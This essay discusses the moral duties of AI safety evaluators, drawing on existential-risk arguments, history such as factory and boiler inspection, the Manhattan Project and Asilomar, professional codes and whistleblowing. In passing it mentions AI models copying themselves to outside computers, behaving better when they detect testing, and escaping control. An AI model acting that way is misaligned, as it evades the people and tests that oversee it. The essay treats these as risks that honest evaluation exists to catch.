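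- This raises humanity's chance of surviving the century by *f* × *r*.
- If humanity survives, it gets this century and, on average, (1 − *r*)/*r* more, which are worth *v*/*r* in total.
- The action is therefore worth *f* × *r* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*.

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%. A higher risk means there is more danger to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel out.

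The value of reducing this century's risk becomes enormous if risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis. The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
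|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only the weekend, she should do a great deal to survive. If it lasts all year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

He doubts the usual reasons for expecting the danger to pass. For example, settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could probably also overcome a few colonists on Mars. In a footnote, he sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. Many AI safety workers hope for this, so he leaves an important part of their case unanswered.

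Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, examines a famous calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom supposed that a billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years, or 10^16 future lives in total. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. But Bostrom means the total risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk has to stay below about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15% to 20%.

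Thorstad adds that Bostrom's billion people might never be born. Birth rates are falling, and one projection he cites puts all future births at only twenty to thirty billion. People also tend to calculate the value of removing one danger as if there were no others. In one model from a well-known study, a $250 billion programme against pandemics would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad included a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000.

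Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, answers that the time of perils can matter even to people who don't believe in it. If the most favourable figure in the table, 160 centuries, has a 1% chance of being right and the simple model's tenth of a century has a 99% chance, the expected value is 1.7 centuries, seventeen times the simple model's value.

Thorstad replied in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, on his blog Reflective Altruism, that Chappell needs an argument for giving the time of perils a 1% chance. Thorstad pointed out that anyone can invent a scenario with huge stakes, such as a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and nobody gives that a 1% chance. The time of perils combines several bold claims: that risk is very high, that it will soon fall perhaps ten-thousandfold or more, and that it will stay low for a million years or longer.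 Chappell responded that people start with different views of what is plausible, and that Thorstad can't treat his own as the default.

We can't settle by arithmetic how likely the time of perils is. But Thorstad concedes that his objections do little against work that is justified by its benefits to people alive today, and the researcher's 8,000 lives are all in that group. Even with a 20% risk per century from everything else, someone who expected to live another forty years would lose only about 4% of that time on average. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, still accepts the argument from future generations but now finds it "unnecessarily roundabout" in public debate. He would rather tell people that AI could kill them and their families within years.

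### Tiny chances of huge outcomes

Even if the arithmetic is right, it seems odd to organise a life around a one-in-a-million chance. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that even the smallest chance of a good enough outcome is better than any certain good. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows how hard this view is to avoid. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. Then he offers a hundred years, with the chance again reduced by a thousandth, and so on. Each swap looks worth making, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person dies.

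Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory of value has an unpleasant implication. It must recommend the whole series of swaps, require people to refuse enormous gains to avoid a tiny extra risk, or imply that a series of improvements need not end with something better than what the person had at the start.

Some people would ignore any chance below a threshold, but they disagree about where to set it. Thorstad mentions the Marquis de Condorcet, who suggested about one in 100,000, and Borel, who suggested one in a million. The philosopher Bradley Monton's threshold is five in 10^16. The researcher in the example should ignore her effect on extinction under Condorcet's threshold but not under Monton's.

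Greaves and MacAskill point out that people already act on risks of one in a million. A cyclist has roughly that chance of dying on a 35-mile ride, and nobody calls wearing a helmet fanatical. Wearing a helmet is a much smaller sacrifice than devoting a career to a cause, but people do make larger sacrifices for unlikely benefits. The philosopher Russell describes a woman who misses a family gathering because her cough, though almost certainly nothing serious, might give her grandfather COVID.

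A threshold also gives strange results when many people work on the same problem. If a thousand researchers each lower the risk by one in a million, together they lower it by one in a thousand, which saves eight million lives in expectation. If each of them ignored her own contribution because it fell below the threshold, that whole benefit would be lost. It makes more sense to ask whether the group's chance of success is negligible, and few people who take AI risk seriously think it is. Fanaticism is a much more serious objection to arguments that rely on 10^24 future people.

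### How much morality can demand

A researcher who saves 8,000 lives over a forty-year career saves an average of nearly one life per working day. If she takes a day off to watch her daughter in a school play, the expected result is nearly one more death. Most people would say she may still go, and a moral theory that forbade it would be hard to believe.

The philosopher Charlotte Unruh thinks the duty to help others has built-in limits. On her view, people must help often enough, but they can choose when and whom to help, and they have no general duty to make the world go as well as possible. Chappell's *In defense of stakes sensitivity* responds with the example of a man whose finger is resting on a button that would send a robot to rescue someone from drowning. Chappell argues that it would be indecent for the man to refuse to press it on the grounds that his own cause is music.

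This is convincing about help that requires no sacrifice, but less so about the school play. Chappell's broader answer is that good people want to do more than the minimum, so we should ask what it would be best to do, whether or not we call it a duty. That lowers the demand considerably, because we can't blame a researcher for going home even if we admire a colleague who gives up her weekends.

Adding up small benefits is also controversial. According to contractualism, an action is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and we test a principle by comparing people's complaints one at a time. The researcher's day off raises each person's risk of death by about one in nine billion, so her daughter's disappointment counts for more than any one person's complaint about the risk. Curran argues that on this view many projects for the far future are wrong, not just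 optional, because they do so little for any one person. Heikkinen finds that Greaves and MacAskill's principle conflicts in the same way with any theory that limits how far small benefits add up.

But contractualism sets strict limits on imposing large risks. A company that raised everyone's chance of dying by 1% would give each of eight billion people a serious complaint. So someone who refuses to add up tiny benefits across people can still demand a great deal from AI developers and the people they employ to check their models.

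### When everything looks like an emergency

When thousands of lives depend on a decision, one lie can seem a minor wrong. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, warn that exceptional actions to prevent catastrophes carry their own dangers. A later version of *Democratising Risk* makes the stronger claim that studying existential risk itself poses a high level of "response risk".

An evaluator might exaggerate a test result to delay a model she thinks is dangerous. Her colleague might hide a bad result because he thinks a delay would give the lead to a more reckless company. Both can say they are protecting eight billion people. Officials can't tell which of them is right, and once they learn that evaluators distort results, they have good reason to discount every report.

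Suppose a lie lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million if nobody finds out, but raises it by four in a million if somebody does, because people stop believing real warnings. The lie then does more harm than good once the chance of discovery exceeds 20%, and someone who badly wants to tell it is in a poor position to estimate that chance.

Greaves and MacAskill's principle does not support such lies, since it applies only when no serious moral rule forbids the act. But Chappell notes that moderate defenders of moral rules allow people to break even the most serious ones when enough is at stake. A person convinced that humanity's survival depends on her could always claim that the stakes are high enough.

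Most people accept some exceptions to rules in an emergency. A driver may run a red light to get a dying passenger to hospital. That emergency ends within minutes, and a court can check the driver's story afterwards. An AI emergency could last for decades, and often only insiders could judge whether it was real. An exception that long, which nobody else can check, amounts to a new rule that insiders may lie. Breaking a confidence to warn people is easier to defend than deceiving them, because it gives others more evidence to check, and professional codes and whistleblowing laws set conditions for it.

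### Duties that come with the job

Someone could reject every calculation so far and still think that AI safety workers have special duties, because other people rely on them. When a swimming pool has a lifeguard, parents watch their children less closely. If the lifeguard falls asleep, the children are in more danger than if there had been no lifeguard.

AI evaluators are in a similar position. Once a company announces that it has tested a model for its ability to help make biological weapons, officials and customers are less likely to demand their own test. An evaluator who approves the model without examining it properly has removed a check that somebody else might have made. Most of the public has never heard of her but relies on her through the company's safety report and the officials who accept it.

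The philosopher David Wiggins, whom Chappell quotes, thinks that many of our duties to help arise from who we are and what we have already committed ourselves to. Chappell accepts that such reasons exist but thinks they add to our general reasons to help people rather than replace them. A duty to do good in general also differs from a duty to someone in particular. Floris (2026) asks whether people alive now owe duties of the second kind to people in the distant future. The evaluator's case is simpler because the people who rely on her are alive now.

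Duties based on reliance don't depend on counterfactual impact. An evaluator has to test the model honestly even if someone equally good would otherwise have taken the job. If she comes to believe her team's work does more harm than good, she has a reason to object or leave, but not to do the tests badly. Her duty also has limits, so she may take the day off for a school play as long as someone tests the model before its release.

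The stakes affect how much care an evaluator must take, just as a pharmacist should check a morphine prescription more carefully than one for vitamin C. Beyond a certain point, though, higher stakes add little to the care required. An airline mechanic, for example, doesn't check the bolts twice as carefully on a plane with twice as many seats. A model that could kill thousands of people already requires about as much care as an evaluator can give.

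Reliance can't explain every duty, because employers decide what each job includes. A company could give its evaluators a very narrow task, promise the public nothing and leave the worst dangers outside everyone's job. Suppose an accountant at an AI company found evidence that a model had copied itself to outside computers. Nobody relies on accountants to notice that, but she should still tell someone. She has a general duty to prevent grave harm when doing so requires little sacrifice, regardless of how AI compares with steam power.

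### Which duties depend on AI's magnitude

The table separates duties that hold on any view of AI from those that require larger claims.

| Possible duty | Main reason for it | How large must AI's effects be? |
|---|---|---|
| Report test results honestly, including doubts | Others rely on the results | Any size |
| Do the checks one has agreed to do, and do them well | Others rely on the checks | Any size |
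| Warn someone about a grave danger one discovers | It prevents serious harm at little cost | Large enough to hurt many people |
| Test for loss of control before releasing a model | The harm could be irreversible | Loss of control must be a real possibility |
| Choose AI safety over other good causes | It may save more lives | Very large, and the work must help more than it harms |
| Give up health or family life for the work | Each extra day may save lives | Very large, and many philosophers deny the duty even then |
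| Put distant generations ahead of people alive now | The future may contain vastly more people | The largest claims, including a time of perils |

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to be an ordinary technology, could accept the first three duties as readily as MacAskill could. The fourth depends hardly at all on economic growth, but on whether people could lose control of AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. The table doesn't include deceiving the public, because a larger catastrophe also makes honest warnings more valuable.

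The duties lower in the table also depend on probabilities. Someone who thinks the danger is a tenth as likely as her colleague does should usually expect a tenth of the benefit from working on it, and might reasonably work on malaria instead. An evaluator who stopped believing in superintelligence could change careers with a clear conscience, but she would still owe the public an honest report on the model she was testing.

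## What inspectors and scientists took to be their duty in earlier transformations

Few people earned a living by looking for dangers in other people's workplaces and machines until the spread of factories and steam engines made this an occupation. The first inspectors had to work out what they owed to workers and passengers, to the owners whose property they entered and to the ministers who employed them. Some of the scientists who later built the atomic bomb or learned to splice genes thought their own work might do enormous harm but, unlike the inspectors, they had not been hired to prevent it.

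### British factory inspectors

Britain's first factory law, passed in 1802, limited pauper apprentices in cotton mills to twelve hours' work a day. Magistrates chose local "visitors" to enforce it. In *Two steps forward, one step back*, Eves describes how some visitors were clergymen whose parishioners owned the mills, and few wanted to confront a neighbour. In the *Factories Act 1833*, the UK Parliament attributed the poor enforcement partly to a lack of officers whose "special Duty" was to enforce the law, and created four inspector posts.

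The Act barred children under nine from most textile mills and limited the hours of everyone under eighteen. An inspector could enter a mill whenever it was running, question people under oath and make rules that bound every owner. He could also try cases and fine an employer up to £20 for an offence. He had to report to the Home Secretary at least twice a year.

The four inspectors had to cover about 3,000 mills, travelling mostly on horseback or by carriage. Until 1844, their assistants had no right to enter the rooms where people worked. Robert Rickards, who was responsible for much of northern England, served for less than three years. Eves writes that he died from overwork, while Martin writes in *Leonard Horner* that he resigned because of ill health.

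Leonard Horner, a former linen merchant, then took over the Lancashire cotton district and stayed until 1859. He thought good working conditions would eventually pay for themselves, and he tried persuasion before prosecution. He had little choice, because magistrates were often manufacturers and could acquit an owner on a technicality or impose a trivial fine. The inspectors brought 868 cases against 397 employers in 1838. Yet according to *Inspectors of Factories*, Horner told the Home Secretary in January 1839 that many owners and workers were still evading the Act.

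Horner wrote his reports for the public as well as for ministers, despite a Home Office rule against raising controversial issues in them. In 1856 he refused to revise a report that accused certain magistrates and manufacturers of deliberately defeating the purpose of the law on dangerous machinery. Martin also describes him exceeding his authority, for example by continuing to judge children's ages by their strength and appearance, probably illegally, after reliable birth certificates became available.

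The dispute of 1856 was about a law of 1844 that required owners to fence dangerous machinery and report accidents. Mill owners argued that a rotating shaft more than seven feet above the floor was safe because of its height. The inspectors replied that there had been 128 serious accidents with such shafts in three years, 35 of them fatal. The owners formed a national association to resist, which Charles Dickens called "The Association for Mangling Operatives", and petitioned without success for Horner's dismissal. Despite the inspectors' strong evidence, Parliament weakened the fencing rule that year and did not repair it until 1891.

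Nobody can say how much the inspectors reduced accidents. The 1833 Act dealt mainly with children's hours and schooling, employers did not have to report accidents until 1844, and Parliament later changed which accidents counted. Historians are more confident about the inspectors' influence on the law. *British Government Inspection, 1832–1875* (1982) reports that many historians consider inspection very important to the period's social reforms, partly because inspectors helped draft new laws and extend their own powers.

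### Steam boilers in the United States

James Watt, whose low-pressure steam engines powered much of early British industry, refused to build high-pressure ones because their boilers might explode. He thought engineers had a personal responsibility for safety and shared the blame for accidents. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson tells this story in a 1990s paper, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). After Watt's patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines. One of them, Richard Trevithick, complained that Watt and his partner were exaggerating the danger to harm a competitor. Watt and his partner did have a commercial interest in low-pressure engines, but they were right about the danger.

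Between 1816 and 1848, boiler explosions on American steamboats killed 2,562 people. Engineers had fitted safety valves and lead plugs designed to melt if a boiler overheated. These devices often failed because engineers did not understand what happened inside a boiler and because crews overrode the devices to get more power.

The federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate why steamboat boilers were exploding. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water in a hot boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994). Most people who ran steamboats probably never saw one.

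Congress passed a weak inspection law in 1838. It gave inspectors no criteria for judging a boiler, and the owner of each boat paid the inspector $5 per visit, so many inspections were careless or fraudulent. Then seven explosions killed more than 700 people in eight months, according to the encyclopedia article *Steamboat Act of 1852*. In August 1852 the U.S. Congress passed a much stronger law for passenger steamers:

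- Inspectors tested every high-pressure boiler each year with water at one and a half times its working pressure.
- They examined engineers and pilots, and could revoke their licences for negligence.
- They could summon witnesses and question them under oath.
- If one board of inspectors refused to approve a boat, the owner could not try another board until he had dealt with its objections.
- Engineers and pilots had to point out every defect to the inspectors, or lose their licences.

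Langlois and colleagues estimated how dangerous steamboats were on the Mississippi and other western rivers. The table shows the average of their yearly rates per billion miles travelled by passengers and crew.

| Years | Explosions | Deaths from explosions |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 44 | 238 |
| 1833–37 | 23 | 221 |
| 1839–43 | 10 | 83 |
| 1848–52 | 8 | 105 |
| 1853–60 | 2.3 | 28 |

Explosions became rarer after each law, but the rate had been falling since the 1820s as mechanics improved their boilers. After allowing for that trend, Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect from the 1838 law. The drop after 1852 was much larger than the trend would explain. They estimate that the explosion rate from 1853 to 1860 would have been about 2.7 times as high if the earlier pattern had continued. The 1852 law may not account for the whole drop, because better pumps and water gauges came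 into wide use at about the same time.

The 1852 law did not cover boilers on land. Legislatures rejected inspection laws for land boilers because the laws would burden people who used portable boilers on farms and at oil wells, who were the people in most danger. An article in the archive Maritime History of the Great Lakes counts 1,985 explosions in country districts from 1886 to 1896, compared with 157 in cities and towns.

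In 1905 boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States and 14 in Britain, which by then enforced high standards. America's population was roughly twice Britain's, which explains only a small part of the gap. That March a boiler at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, exploded and killed 58 people. Inspectors had checked its interior about a year earlier and its exterior a month before, according to the New England Historical Society.

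Engineers then wrote their own standard. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) began work on a boiler code in 1911 and published the 1914 edition in 1915. The man who proposed it was president of both the society and a boiler company, and the committee's chairman had served on Massachusetts's board of boiler rules. The code had no legal force until governments adopted it. In December 1919, seven chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors so that every state would apply the same code and have equally qualified inspectors. Eventually, 49 of the 50 states wrote parts of the code into law.

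ASME calls the safety record of boilers built to its code outstanding, but it publishes no comparison of accidents before and after. Boiler accidents killed 400 to 500 people a year in the early 1900s, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations. Explosions became much rarer during the twentieth century, but better steel helped, and so did the electric motors that replaced steam engines in factories. There is clearer evidence that inspectors found real faults. A boiler insurer reported in 1920 that 393,900 internal inspections had found 23,063 dangerous defects, about one for every seventeen inspections.

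### The physicists and the bomb

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago wrote the Franck Report, named after their chairman, James Franck. They believed that a surprise nuclear attack on Japan would destroy other countries' trust in the United States and start an arms race. America could stay ahead for only a few years, they argued, because scientists everywhere knew the basic physics. They urged the government to first demonstrate the bomb to observers from many countries, in a desert or on a barren island.

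The seven also explained why they were giving political advice. Scientists had once been able to disclaim responsibility for how others used their discoveries, but the seven thought this danger was too great for them to do so. They were also among the very few people who knew the bomb was coming, so the public could not yet speak for itself.

Franck took the report to Washington. Within days, four of the project's leading scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, advised the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6 and Nagasaki three days later. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, about as soon as the report had warned. A demonstration might not have prevented the arms race, since Soviet spies were already inside the Manhattan Project.

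Leo Szilárd, one of the seven, then organised a petition in which he and other scientists asked President Truman to tell Japan the terms of surrender, and give it the chance to accept them, before using the bomb. The petition never reached Truman, and the general in charge of the project looked for evidence that Szilárd had broken the law. The scientists had more influence once the public knew about the bomb. Some of them founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and many lobbied successfully in 1946 for civilian control of atomic energy.

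Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the work at Los Alamos because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first and thought the Allies would need one to deter Hitler from using it. In late 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project, and he left that December. Security officers suspected him of spying for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues his real reason for leaving. His departure therefore could not persuade anyone else to leave, and it did not noticeably delay the bomb.

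Rotblat moved into medical physics and spent much of his life working against nuclear weapons. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could talk privately about disarmament. Many historians think these talks helped governments reach the partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, though nobody can separate their effect from that of ordinary diplomacy. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

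### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a method known as recombinant DNA. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

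About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if the precautions matched the danger. Researchers would do riskier experiments in more secure laboratories, with bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and would put off the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules for the researchers it funded in 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as evidence grew that the research was safe.

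No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA. The precautions may have prevented one, or the danger may always have been small. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, so the meeting dealt with accidents by careful scientists and not with deliberate misuse.

### Which of these AI safety work resembles

Inspectors learned from accidents that were frequent and limited in scale. A burst boiler could kill dozens of people, but engineers could then study the pieces and improve the next boiler. The physicists had no series of accidents to study, only one approaching decision that they could not discuss in public. Inspectors also had legal authority, whereas the Franck Report could only advise.

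Much AI safety work, like the inspectors' work, deals with harms that happen often enough for people to count them, such as fraud, faulty medical advice and insecure code, and to use what they learn to improve the next model. But most AI evaluators cannot enter a company uninvited, question its staff under oath or fine it, and no test of an AI model is as well established as testing a boiler by filling it with water under pressure. The science is more like that of the 1820s, when people built safety devices for boilers they did not understand.

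Loss of control and engineered pandemics are closer to the physicists' problem, because the first bad accident might be beyond repair. Congress passed an effective steamboat law only after thousands of people had died. If people waited for the same kind of evidence about an AI system that could take power, it would come too late for anyone to act on it.

Saunders spent three years at OpenAI on teams preparing for AI more capable than the people supervising it. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he writes that during that time he sometimes imagined he had joined the Manhattan Project to protect the world from Hitler, and then watched the news from Hiroshima knowing that he had "some small share of the responsibility". He likes to think he would have resigned as Rotblat did, or signed Szilárd's petition, but he says he does not know.

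Saunders concludes from the comparison that people who build something dangerous because a worse competitor might build it first should write down in advance what would make them stop, and keep checking how close the competitor is. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when Germany gave up its bomb effort, but the project continued. Saunders also thinks that anyone who takes risks with other people's lives should seek the broadest legitimate approval they can get, and he points out that the project was kept secret from most of Congress. In his view, someone who can no longer follow these rules should normally leave.

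Saunders began to think this way when OpenAI drafted a policy on dangerous models. The draft did not say whether the company would release a model it had rated a critical risk, and a senior executive asked whether it might sometimes want to. Saunders and others objected, and OpenAI promised not to release such models unless it could first reduce the risk, but the chief executive could still overrule the company's safety advisers. Saunders later lost trust in OpenAI's leadership and resigned, as several safety researchers at AI companies have done.

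The comparison with the Manhattan Project fits the reasons people give for joining, and how a race can continue after those reasons no longer apply. It fits the organisations less well, since a government ran the Manhattan Project, as Tooze points out, and private companies build AI. The physicists also knew fairly well what their bomb would do, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether their systems could take control. Some scientists had feared that the first nuclear test might set fire to the atmosphere. Saunders could accept the test because calculations had ruled this out, but he would have opposed it if the chance had been one in a thousand. He doubts that anyone can calculate the risks of AI so precisely. One reader replied that the calculations for the test were not conclusive either, and that Fermi and others kept rechecking them until the day of the test.

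AI companies also face a long series of decisions, while the physicists faced only one. Saunders expects the companies to gamble again with each more capable model. Evaluators can therefore learn from one release to the next, as boiler inspectors learned from experience, until a model is dangerous enough for a single mistake to be irreversible, and nobody knows which release that would be.

Asilomar is the most encouraging precedent for acting before anyone gets hurt. But the biologists who agreed to pause were mostly academics with little money at stake, and many depended on a single funder that could enforce the rules. AI companies have investors and rivals, and their safety staff cannot stop work by agreeing among themselves.

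An evaluator inside an AI company is in some ways most like a steamboat engineer, who worked for the owner and knew the boiler better than any visiting inspector. Until 1852, an engineer who pointed out a crack might lose his job. After that, he had a federal inspector to tell and could lose his licence for keeping quiet.

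## What AI safety workers owe in their daily work

Most AI evaluators have no inspector they can report a danger to, and they don't hold a licence that could be taken away if they hid one. The closest thing they have to written duties is the codes of engineering and computing societies. These codes put the public first, but the societies have little power to enforce them on people who test AI models.

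### What the professional codes require

The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". IEEE, a worldwide engineering association, uses the same words and adds that members must promptly disclose anything that might endanger people. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018) makes the public good the "paramount consideration" for everyone who works in computing.

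The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics also requires an engineer to keep her employer's secrets unless the law or the code itself allows her to reveal them. But if a manager overrules her in a way that endangers life or property, she must notify her employer and any other appropriate authority. If he insists that she sign plans that break engineering standards, she must refuse, tell the authorities and leave the project. In an ordinary disagreement, she can accept the manager's decision and keep working.

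The ACM asks for "extraordinary care" with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers have to keep reassessing those risks as people use it, or not release it. Most frontier AI models have risks that nobody can reliably predict, so one round of tests before release would not be enough.

These codes bind AI safety workers only weakly. ACM's main sanction concerns membership, which AI companies don't require. Engineering codes have more force where the law requires a licensed engineer's signature, because a state board can take the licence away. But many engineers at American manufacturers need no licence. According to Communications of the ACM, the 1992 version of the computing code presented its principles as ideals that a responsible professional should aspire to.

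A disciplinary board for AI evaluators would struggle to define competent work. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) noted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that AI evaluation lacks a rigorous science. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected the field's papers for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, they found that it has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and they had to gather many papers from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. Professional bodies such as the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI are only starting to appear. The ACM holds that where no proper standard of care exists, professionals have a duty to see that somebody develops one.

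### Honest and independent testing

Even without a board, an evaluator can work out most of her duties from the codes and the fact that other people rely on her results.

An AI safety worker should report all her results, including tests the model failed and tests her team abandoned. Suppose a test wrongly passes a dangerous model 30% of the time. If the team keeps adjusting the test and runs it up to five times, the chance that the model passes at least once is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%, assuming the runs are independent. Someone who reads only about the pass will think the test was much stricter than it was. A team can have honest reasons to repeat a test, such as a software fault, but the report should list every run and explain why the team discarded any of them.

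Safety workers who report that a test found no misbehavior should also state what the test can't show. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each run, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so 300 clean runs rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1%. If people used the model a million times a day, a failure rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 10,000 failures daily.

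Safety evaluations assume that the tests resemble real use, but a model might behave better when it can tell that someone is testing it. If two evaluators spend two days failing to get dangerous advice from a model, they haven't shown that a determined criminal would fail after two months. Evaluators should therefore report how long they tried, what tools they had and which version of the model they tested. Similarly, NSPE requires engineers to date their reports because findings can go out of date.

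All three societies expect members to disclose conflicts of interest, and at AI companies these can be large. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, had nearly $2 million in vested equity. If an evaluator held that much and her honest report delayed a release, cutting the company's value by 5%, she could lose about $100,000. NSPE forbids engineers to accept a commission that depends on the outcome if it might compromise their judgement. Owning shares in the company whose model one is testing is uncomfortably close to accepting such a commission.

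Outside evaluators have interests too. A testing firm may need the company's permission to examine its next model, and a charity may depend on donors who already believe that AI is dangerous. Disclosing these interests doesn't remove the bias, but it lets readers allow for it.

Pressure to approve a release often comes as a request to change the wording. A manager might ask an evaluator to replace "we could not rule out that the model helps with weapons" with "we found no evidence that it does". Both sentences could be true, but the second is far more reassuring. The evaluator should keep the first, record her objection and refuse to sign a version she thinks is misleading. She doesn't have to win the argument about the release, which may properly be the manager's decision, but whoever decides should see her finding as she wrote it.

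Evaluators should be just as careful not to exaggerate danger. ACM warns that "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful", and IEEE members promise to be honest and realistic in their estimates. Suppose a model explains one step in making a toxin, and any chemistry student could find the same step in a textbook. The headline "AI helps make chemical weapons" would be true but misleading. An evaluator may be tempted to use it anyway, because alarming results attract journalists and grants. A fairer test would compare people who have the model with people who have only a search engine. Likewise, someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe should say 10%, not that a catastrophe is coming.

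### Reputation and tolerable risk

A worker can do all of this and still suspect that her employer mainly wants her research for its public image. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It also considered how each kind of research could benefit the companies through a better reputation, easier compliance with regulations or a more useful product.

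The largest group, 39% of the papers, was about improving human feedback, the method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. This makes chatbots less offensive, which protects a company's reputation, and more helpful, which helps sell them. Only one paper involved deliberately creating a misbehaving model to study it, and none was mainly about containing a model that might be working against its developer. Delaney and colleagues could not count unpublished research, and they left the values of staff and executives out of their analysis. The companies have since published more on several of the neglected topics.

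Research that helps a company's image can still make its models safer, so we learn little from the motive alone. A more useful question is whether a bad result could have delayed the release or changed the model. If no result could have done either, the evaluation was publicity. An evaluator who realises this should tell her managers, and make sure the published report doesn't imply that the tests influenced the decision.

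Someone also has to decide how much danger is acceptable. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) notes that an international standard defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and that what is tolerable depends on society's current values. AI companies mostly check whether their models stay within limits they wrote themselves. Meta, for example, has committed to go ahead only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but Meta sets those levels. Singhal concludes that such policies provide security, in the sense that they enforce a boundary, but don't establish that the whole system is safe.

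Singhal accepts that these limits can still reduce real dangers. Companies also have little other guidance, since no legislature has said what chance of an AI catastrophe it would tolerate. Governments set such limits in other fields. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for instance, suggests that an industrial site should not normally expose anyone living nearby to more than a one in 10,000 chance of death per year.

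Evaluators shouldn't set the limit either, because knowing how to measure a risk doesn't give them the authority to accept it on behalf of others. An evaluator can keep her estimate of the risk separate from the judgment of whether it is acceptable. She might write, "We think there is a one in 1,000 chance that this model escapes our control", which others can dispute. Writing only that the risk is "acceptable" presents a political decision as a technical one. Until a public body sets a limit, she can press her company to publish the estimate and name the person who accepted the risk.

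### When whistleblowing is permitted or required

Sometimes a company ignores or hides what its staff have found. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the dangers the employees feared were not yet illegal. The employees asked companies to create anonymous ways to raise concerns, support open debate, stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, and not punish staff who go public after other routes fail.

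The letter was about what companies should allow. Philosophers have also asked when an employee *ought* to speak. The best-known answer comes from Richard De George, who developed it while writing about the Ford Pinto, a car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could burst in a rear collision. In his view, an employee may blow the whistle if three conditions hold:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
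2. She has told her immediate superior about the danger.
3. If that achieved nothing, she has tried every other channel inside the company, up to the board if necessary.

Whistleblowing becomes a duty only if two more conditions hold:

4. She has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial person that she is right.
5. She has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and that this is worth the risk to herself.

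The philosopher Michael Davis thought this account fitted real whistleblowers badly. They often suffer for speaking out, seldom prevent the harm and in many cases reveal something that has already happened. One of his examples is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Boisjoly told investigators about the warnings only after the shuttle had exploded, too late to save the crew.

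Davis based the duty on complicity instead. An employee has to reveal what she learned through her job if she works for the organisation voluntarily, believes that it is doing something seriously wrong, and believes that her own work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks. Both beliefs have to be justified and true. On this view, Boisjoly had to testify because his silence would have helped his employer mislead the investigators.

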